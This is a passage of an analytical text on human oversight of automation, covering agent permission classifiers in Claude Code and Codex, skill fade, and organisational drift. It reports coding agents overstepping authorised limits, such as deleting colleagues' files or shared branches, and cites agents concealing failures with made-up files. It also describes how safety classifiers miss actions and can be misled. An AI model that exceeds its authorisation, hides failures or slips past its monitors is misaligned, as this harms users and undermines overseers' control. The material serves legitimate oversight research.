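### Adding what was missing to the measure

One could reasonably object that if the problem is uncounted noise, the solution is to count it. A map layer for noise would not be hard to add, and the developers could tell the software to avoid low routes over houses. Optimising would then reduce the noise as efficiently as it had increased it.

They would still have to decide how much the noise matters. Compared with release 1, release 5 has 36 fewer conflicts a day and 2,300 more homes under busy low routes. Release 5 is an improvement only if one conflict a day is worse than noise over about 64 homes. This is a trade-off on level 4. Residents and delivery companies will answer it differently, and collecting more data will not settle it. Until somebody with a mandate decides, the team cannot say whether four releases of work have made the system better or worse.

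A measurement also gets made only if somebody wants it. Noise pollution was one of the problems raised in the drone researchers' first workshop, but the simulator's map did not show it. The Department of Human Services could easily have widened what it measured. Complaints came to less than 1% of the letters sent, but Glenn suspected that this was because the department had resolved many people's problems by reassessing their debts and had not recorded these as complaints. Counting how many debts shrank on reassessment, and by how much, would have exposed the error early, but managers under pressure to show savings had little reason to ask for that count.

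Optimising a wider measure can still remove the human. If the developers added noise to the measure, they could remove Sam by the same steps while both figures improved and something else went uncounted, such as drones filming people in their gardens. If each addition leaves less harm to discover, Sam's chance of noticing the rest could eventually become too small to justify her salary, and the team would then be right to let her go. Widening the measure would not let Sam offer the helicopter a tube, though. The designers would also have to widen the set of actions.

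### When a machine suggests the new frame

This argument does not depend on people being better than machines at seeing a situation differently. The software in release 5 cannot see it differently because it has data only on conflicts and can respond only with the remedies its developers gave it. Another program, with access to noise complaints, school timetables and the minutes of council meetings, could well flag the low routes. It could also check every flight, which Sam never could, and might flag them in release 2, when only 700 homes were affected.

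Lundberg and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the "Computer in Brussels" might introduce a new goal of its own. They worry that this would limit people's freedom to set theirs. On level 5, they distinguish the "mandate" to set goals from the "ability" to do so, and the same distinction is useful for frames. The ability to reframe is the ability to see that another answer to "what kind of situation is this?" fits better, and the authority to reframe is the right to make the system work by that answer.

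In Robodebt, the department's lawyers and the tribunal members could see what was wrong with income averaging, but the lawyers could only advise and the tribunal could only overturn the debts that came before it. The officials who designed the scheme changed the frame by treating a discrepancy as a debt, although only parliament could pass the legislation this required. A machine that assessed the situation better than any of them would have made little difference if its findings had gone to the same officials.

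So a better machine addresses the problem of ability. If it suggests counting noise, the city council still has to decide whether to accept more conflicts or slower deliveries in return for less noise. The council can delegate some of this decision in advance, for example by letting the software reroute drones around houses as long as no delivery takes more than three minutes longer. Within that limit, the software has both the ability and the authority to reroute drones without further approval.

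Keeping the rest of the authority with people has a drawback that grows as machines get better at reframing. People can be slow or refuse to listen. Australia's government took almost three years to give up averaging after the newspapers had explained what was wrong with it. If the machine is usually right, each delay does harm, which is a reason to delegate more. But a council needs a way to judge how far to trust the proposals it receives. In release 1 it could have asked Sam, who looked at the traffic 400 times a day, but by release 5 only the people living under the drones look at them regularly.

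## A case with data: permission prompts in coding agents

Sam's five releases are invented, but a real product went through similar steps in 2026, and its maker published figures. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, a program that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. These commands range from running a test to deleting a database, so a person or a machine has to approve them. Between March and August, Anthropic changed who performs this control activity by default, from the user to a machine.

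### From a prompt for each action to a classifier

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent by default asked for approval before every command and file change. This is level 5 on the ten-step scale, and it meant that nobody could give the agent a long task and leave it to run unattended.

Many users automated the approval themselves by writing allow rules, which let any command that fits a pattern run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow rule by June 2026, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Of these rules, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with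 the permission checks off.

A user who tires of approving the same test script might allow every command that begins with "python". The next script could then delete files without a prompt.

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model) decides in the user's place whether to allow or block an action. At first it was an option for customers on one plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users can still switch back to approving actions by hand.

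### Three tiers and two stages

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead, and so do those that match a user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode ignores the very broad rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes.
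3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage cut this to 0.4%.

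The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the stages on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a project), and it starts deleting branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. The first stage missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

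In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change isn't permission to overwrite its history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it should block. Anthropic also withholds the results of earlier commands, since these can contain text from outsiders. But if the agent then cancels a job by its number, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

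After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If 10 in every 10,000 commands were dangerous (an invented figure), the classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones at the March error rates. If every block went to the user, most of the questions would still be about harmless commands, so it makes sense to let the agent try something else first. The drawback is that Claude Code does not ask the user after a single block, even if the blocked command was very dangerous.

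Auto mode moves a user who watches the screen from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It can also take people out of the loop for hours. At Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic cites, research agents run overnight and return finished work for review in the morning.

### One dangerous command for each tester

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

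The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports how the two sets overlap, which matters more for deciding whether to keep a person as a second check. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The classifier missed 116 commands in all, so testers caught about 5% of its misses. In the formula for whether a human check is worthwhile, h is therefore about 0.05, far below the 0.6 in Sam's example. Adding these testers behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

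The testers had less reason to be careful than most users do, because they weren't working on their own projects and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could be badly damaged. A developer whose own database is at stake would probably check more carefully. But to match the classifier on these commands, developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did.

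Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database.

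This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or safer projects. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. Unlike the experiment, though, the comparison provides some evidence from people working on their own code.

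All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. But for some of the testing it brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tried synthetic attacks on the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

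### Fatigue is only part of the explanation

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. In the tester study, people caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system can be less safe when it asks a person to approve more actions.

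Yet even early in a session, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command. Fatigue explains why the share who didn't approve it fell from 17% to 5%, but probably not why that share was so low to begin with.

The prompts may be part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a decision because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information from outside it, such as earlier steps in the task.

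People do better when they can understand the request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each described in plain words. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the testers' rate.

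In a second group, a model approved eight of the requested actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9%, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 brought no improvement. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They mostly set their rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

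Yan's participants had an easier job than a programmer. The session lasted about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so there was plenty to notice. The actions were also milder, and some people may have been happy to have the lounge pass. The study is good evidence that a human check can do far better than 13.6%, but not that it would do so over hundreds of technical prompts.

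Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving an agent's actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive.

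### The same change at OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can reach, and needs approval only to go outside it. With a feature called Auto-review, a second AI agent gives that approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation explains that the sandbox limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes.

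Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After those seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Without Auto-review, the user would have received 720 prompts.

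OpenAI's reasons were much the same as Anthropic's. Users were switching to a mode with no restrictions, writing rules that allowed every Python command, or approving commands they didn't fully understand.

Most permission requests are harmless, so an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. In tests on real traffic, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it. Claude Code's users approve 97% of theirs, which Anthropic presents as a sign that many click without reading. The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than that approval rate.

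In OpenAI's test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of a set of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier stopped 83%, but its cases were real, so the two figures don't show which is better. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox. The sandbox has an advantage over any reviewer, human or machine, because its limits hold even when nobody recognises a command as dangerous.

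### Safe commands that the user did not want

Both companies mainly measured whether the machine stops dangerous actions. But a command can be routine and still be wrong for a particular user. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently tested for this problem on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but it proposes deleting a colleague's as well, and the checker approves.

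The 128 tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier test of auto mode for which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) made the tasks ambiguous on purpose. On these tasks, the three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's intended limits. Yang and colleagues then stated those limits in each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Actions outside the limits | Wrongly approved, limits unstated | Wrongly approved, limits stated | Permitted actions wrongly blocked, before and after |
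|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% and 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% and 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% and 2% |

The samples are small, and the classifiers' results vary between runs. Claude Code's classifier made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three runs on the same 24 actions. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary work, where fewer requests are as ambiguous as these.

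The reason for the mistakes is clearer than their frequency. Of the 143 actions outside the limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A stronger model did not reliably help, because the checker could not work out by reasoning whose files the user had in mind. The user knew, but a permission prompt would have helped only if the user had read it closely enough to notice the colleague's name.

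Stating the limits at the start worked better than either kind of check. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no actions outside those limits in 384 runs. Stated limits work much like Sam's geofences. However, Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, or discover them only when the agent crosses one.

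Even when the limits were stated, Codex's reviewer sometimes judged whether an action was permitted by how much harm it would do. It rated 30 of the actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, nearly always noting that the effect was small or reversible. Deleting a colleague's file may well be reversible, but the user still had not allowed it.

### What people still notice

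Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A command is at level 1 or 2 of the levels of control, while a plan is at level 3 and often involves the goals above it. People therefore seem to keep exercising judgement at the higher levels after they have largely stopped at the lower ones.

The gap doesn't measure attention alone. An agent's plan probably needs changing more often than a single command does, so an equally careful reader would reject more plans. But the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed reported a similar pattern in their own interventions. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands.

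A permission prompt is a poor place to correct such problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115. It recommends that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, because an agent that is refused one command can pursue the same bad plan with the next. It also warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, as an allow rule does when a tired user creates it.

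Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code before auto mode existed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

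Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the same data that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption. The increase might also come from experienced users attempting harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

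The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many came in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who looks up after 50 seconds may find the work already done. This is usually tolerable, because few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated the share at only 0.8% in a separate sample of actions by agents that its customers had built. For those actions, an interruption can't replace a check beforehand, because it may come too late.

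Anthropic argues from its usage data that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The tester study supports this more strongly than the usage data do. A rule that made people click through every command would create a record of human approval but little protection.

### A well-chosen degree of automation, or drift?

Most users are better off letting the machine approve individual commands. It catches far more of the dangerous ones than they do, and they still decide what the task is, which plan to follow and when to stop, decisions they seem to make with more care. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode, and concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request.

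Anthropic decided openly to change the default, after months of testing, and announced the date, so that change was not drift. The spread of allow rules was much closer to drift. Each user made a small exception to save time, and before long a large share of them had given up most of the check without deciding to. Auto mode partly reversed this by setting aside the broadest rules. If a user had allowed every Python command, a classifier now checks those commands.

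The October announcement is harder to judge because it extends the default to most Claude apps, while Anthropic notes that the published data are specifically for Claude Code. Programmers can usually compare versions of their files and restore an old one, but people who use an assistant for email or purchases often can't undo what it does. The limits they care about may also be as unstated as those in the ambiguous coding tasks. The new default may still be right for them, but the tester study isn't evidence that it is.

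Approving plans would be the obvious next activity to automate, because waiting for a person to read a plan also delays the agent. A company that counted only dangerous actions would see little loss from automating it, since a plan can be bad without containing a dangerous command. But automating plan approval would be a much larger step than automating command approval, because it would take over work on level 3 and above, where users still object more than a third of the time.

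Approving commands automatically also reduces the evidence of what users don't want. Anthropic drew its 52 overeager actions partly from sessions where an employee had refused a request. Its staff have since told the developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Employees can't refuse requests they no longer receive, so more of the new test cases will have to come from actions that the classifier blocked or that somebody noticed afterwards.

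## How supervisors lose skill and attention, and how small steps add up

The testers who approved dangerous commands got worse within a single session. Other losses develop over months or years, and rest doesn't reverse them. In release 4 of the drone system, Sam makes only the eight decisions a day that are hardest for the model, instead of 400. If the model fails, she has to take over all the traffic with very little recent practice.

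### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial process control and on the flight deck. Bainbridge begins with designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the job. They automate what they can, which leaves the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent years watching may control the process no better than a beginner, and will discover this during a fault. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was too large.

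Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Sam's successor would lack it too. Someone hired at release 4 would need 50 working days to decide as many conflicts as Sam decided in one day of release 1, and would hardly ever see an ordinary conflict.

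The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act immediately after a failure doesn't have time to do this.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Good automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

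If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls such work "one of the worst types, it is very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop the operators switching the process to manual.

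Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The paper is mostly an argument from experience and a few early studies. Researchers later tested parts of it by deliberately making automation fail.

### Experiments on taking over

Much of this research concerns situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then made the program fail. Participants who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost track less.

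In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had thirty people do a simulated control task. A person, a computer or both could monitor the displays, generate options, choose one and carry it out. Having the computer carry out the chosen option helped most while everything worked, but people then recovered less well when the automation failed. When the computer chose the option, people reported less workload and were more aware of the situation, although performance improved only slightly. Results were worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

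These results don't fit a simple rule that more automation leaves people less aware. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to look for a general pattern. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking correlated with the ranking of the results. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

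| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. For example, a more automated navigation aid for surgeons should make them faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them in greater difficulty when it fails or makes a mistake.

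The correlations show how consistent the pattern is, but not how much performance people lost, because small and large differences can produce the same ranking. The losses appeared to be worst when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. In that comparison, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure. The boundary is plausible, since people who choose an action have to think about the situation first, but two experiments are weak evidence for a design rule.

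### The dispute over realistic work

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four experiments recruited anyone else, and that one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another of the four used working air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation had no detectable effect on any of the six measures.

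*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

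*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) also describes earlier nuclear simulator studies. In one from 2009, the automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had lost track of the plant, narrowed them down to 17 probable cases and had experts examine each one. They concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

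Another of these studies casts doubt on the scales themselves. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce experts' classification of six realistic scenarios by level of automation, using records of how often and how long each automatic device was active. They could justify almost any classification, depending on how they did the calculation. If nobody can say which level a real job is at, the level cannot predict how well people will do it. Similarly, several airlines ranked the automatic functions of their aircraft by level, then dropped the ranking because pilots combine those functions in ways that do not form a single scale.

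In their reply, Wickens and colleagues argue that the experiment with licensed crews did not test the trade-off, which concerns what happens when the system helping the operators stops or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve failed in the simulated plant, but the procedure system helping the crews kept working. A system that helps people deal with faults should improve their handling of a faulty valve.

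They also object that the measure of awareness asked operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a loss. Wickens and colleagues accept that their own evidence included few professionals, and they consider the question open for real workplaces.

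Jamieson and Skraaning were answering a position paper by Kaber that had started this debate. By their account, Kaber agreed that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results, but thought that designers should keep using the levels until they had something better, and that researchers should describe in more detail how people respond to each one. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail will help a concept that has predicted so little in 65 years. In later slides titled *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) recommends using the levels early in a design and adding other methods once there are prototypes and people to observe.

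The laboratory experiments give good evidence that people can lose track of a task within a session when a machine makes the decisions. The nuclear studies show that professionals don't always do so, at least while the system that supports them works. Neither set of studies followed people for long enough to test Bainbridge's claim about fading skill. The students in the experiments had hardly any skill to lose, and a few simulator sessions cannot show how years of watching would affect a licensed crew's skill.

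### Skill loss after working with AI

A study of colonoscopy comes closer to testing that claim. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined the records of experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which had introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of patients. In the months afterwards, the share was 22.4% in the examinations they did without the AI.

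The doctors therefore found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients, and inexperience cannot explain the drop. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the difference.

In a 2026 experiment, Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them junior, to work with an unfamiliar code library either with or without an AI assistant. In a test afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The assistant saved only about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

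The doctors in one study seem to have lost some of a skill they had, while the programmers in the other gained less of a skill they were supposed to be learning. The programmers' shortfall may be harder for an employer to notice, because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

catlab (2026), a research group at Clemson University, questions how far the older findings apply to generative AI in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. The group argues that the classic effects were found in trained operators working in narrow fields, whereas generative AI gathers information, analyses it, decides and drafts the action for people with no training, on any subject. It is not yet known whether the effects persist, grow or change under these conditions. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, since many of the "trained operators" were students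 with a few hours' practice. Still, somebody who asks an AI to draft a contract may have no drafting skill to lose, and so be unable to take over from the AI.

### When poor approvals feed back into training

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking results and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than the user can read them, so the user takes shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The more work users hand over, the less practice they get at the judgements their supervision depends on.

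Mitchell and colleagues add a step that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether users approve what the system does. If tired supervisors approve bad work, it can enter the training data as an example of good work. The system may then learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim, which makes supervisors even less likely to read carefully.

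A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a developer. An agent makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad. A careful supervisor rejects 60 of the bad ones and approves everything else, so the approval rate is 94% and about 4% of the approved proposals are bad. A tired supervisor rejects only 20 of the bad ones. The approval rate rises to 98%, and about 8% of the approved proposals are now bad. A developer who counts approvals as successes will think the agent has improved, and will train the next version on twice as many bad examples.

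This can happen without anyone intending it if developers reward approval instead of the well-checked work they want. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent could learn which failures its supervisor often misses, and they cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or using unsupported results.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that tired people don't read explanations closely and may trust a system more because it offers one. The third is that better-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. They reject this, partly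 because AI trained on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people who give them.

This is a position paper with no new measurements, and some of its evidence is indirect. For example, early results link writing essays with a language model to lower brain connectivity, but we can infer little from them about whether someone would catch an agent deleting the wrong files. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. It is well reasoned for systems whose developers train on users' approvals, but developers can avoid the loop by independently checking a sample of those approvals. The loop also weakens as developers rely less on human feedback, although Mitchell and colleagues see that as a further loss of human correction.

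### How organisations drift

Lost skill becomes more dangerous if an organisation keeps changing the work in small steps. Theories of organisational accidents describe several ways this happens.

In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, whose abstraction hierarchy underlies the levels of control, described two pressures that tend to move everyday practice towards the boundary of safe operation. Managers push to cut costs, and workers look for ways to do the work with less effort. People feel these pressures every day, but may not know where the boundary is until they cross it. In Rasmussen's account, this can happen without anyone making a bad decision, because each adjustment can be a sensible response to that week's pressures.

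In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and scholar of organisations, studied the case and found that the units involved had each adapted the written rules to their own work. This caused little trouble while they operated separately, but became lethal when they met and each assumed that the others were following the original rules. Snook called this gradual move away from the written rules "practical drift".

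The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the standard itself can move. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles came back safely, so the engineers analysed it and came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". The engineers discussed the damage openly and followed their procedures, so a rule against breaking procedures would not have helped.

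All three mechanisms could operate in Sam's control room. Delivery companies press for shorter waiting times, and Sam is glad to have fewer alerts. The team that maintains the geofences may assume that she still looks at every low route, because she did when they wrote their instructions. When the developers lower the model's confidence threshold from 95% to 80% and nothing bad happens, they start to treat 80% as normal and consider the next reduction from there.

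### How lost skill justifies the next step

The formula for the value of a human check treats Sam's catch rate, h, as fixed. But if h depends on practice, each release that gives her less to do also lowers her measured value.

In the original example, the program caught 90% of harmful changes, Sam caught 60% of the rest, and her check paid for itself if a harmful change cost more than about €8,300. Suppose the program now catches 99% and Sam, who is out of practice, catches only 15% of what it misses. That threshold rises to about €333,000, 40 times as high. The better program accounts for a factor of ten and Sam's lost practice for a factor of four.

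Suppose a harmful change costs €200,000. When Sam is in practice, each of her reviews prevents €1.20 of expected harm and costs €0.50. When she is out of practice, each review prevents only €0.30. The team measures her when she is out of practice, correctly finds that each review loses €0.20, and removes the check. An earlier release caused this loss, but the measurement doesn't show that. With enough practice to restore her catch rate, each review would again prevent €0.70 more harm than it costs, so it would pay to keep her as long as the practice cost less than €0.70 per review.

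This argument doesn't always favour keeping the human. If a harmful change costs €50,000, Sam prevents only €0.30 of harm per review even when she is in practice, so the team should remove the check. A skill is also worth keeping only if somebody will need it. Sam can safely forget how to steer a single drone if the drones always avoid each other and nobody expects her to step in.

Kaber uses cars to describe when lost skill becomes dangerous. Automation first takes over frequent, simple tasks such as keeping a safe distance, while the driver remains responsible for rarer and harder situations. If drivers lose the skill for these harder situations faster than engineers can automate them, then for a while neither the driver nor the car can handle them well. Kaber is modelling how the problem could develop, and presents no measurements of how fast drivers lose skill or how fast engineers automate.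 Sam's employer could still usefully compare how quickly she is losing a skill with how soon a tested replacement will be ready.

Software security is going through a similar series of steps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how AI first helps programmers and then writes whole modules. AI also starts by helping the people who defend a system and those who test it by attacking it, and then takes over both jobs. Each step looks like a modest extension of the one before, but at the end AI builds, defends and tests the software without any person taking part.

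Good results support many of these steps. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition that prohibited human help, the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The average cost was about $152 per task. An organisation that kept people on all this work to preserve their skills would leave many flaws unrepaired.

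People who have an AI write their code may also misjudge how good the code is. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. If such programmers later review an AI's code, their low rate of catching flaws will seem to justify leaving the review to another AI.

That second AI, the checker, may share the blind spots of the first, the builder. Ghanem therefore proposes comparing how often the checker misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. For example, if the builder leaves a flaw in 10% of its tasks and the checker misses 20% of flaws planted by others, an unnoticed flaw should remain in 2% of tasks if the two fail independently. If one remains in 6%, the checker is missing the builder's flaws three times as often as other flaws, and the pair is much less safe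 than one would expect from testing them separately. Ghanem says nobody has yet measured whether AI builders, defenders and attackers all fail together.

### Recognising drift before an accident

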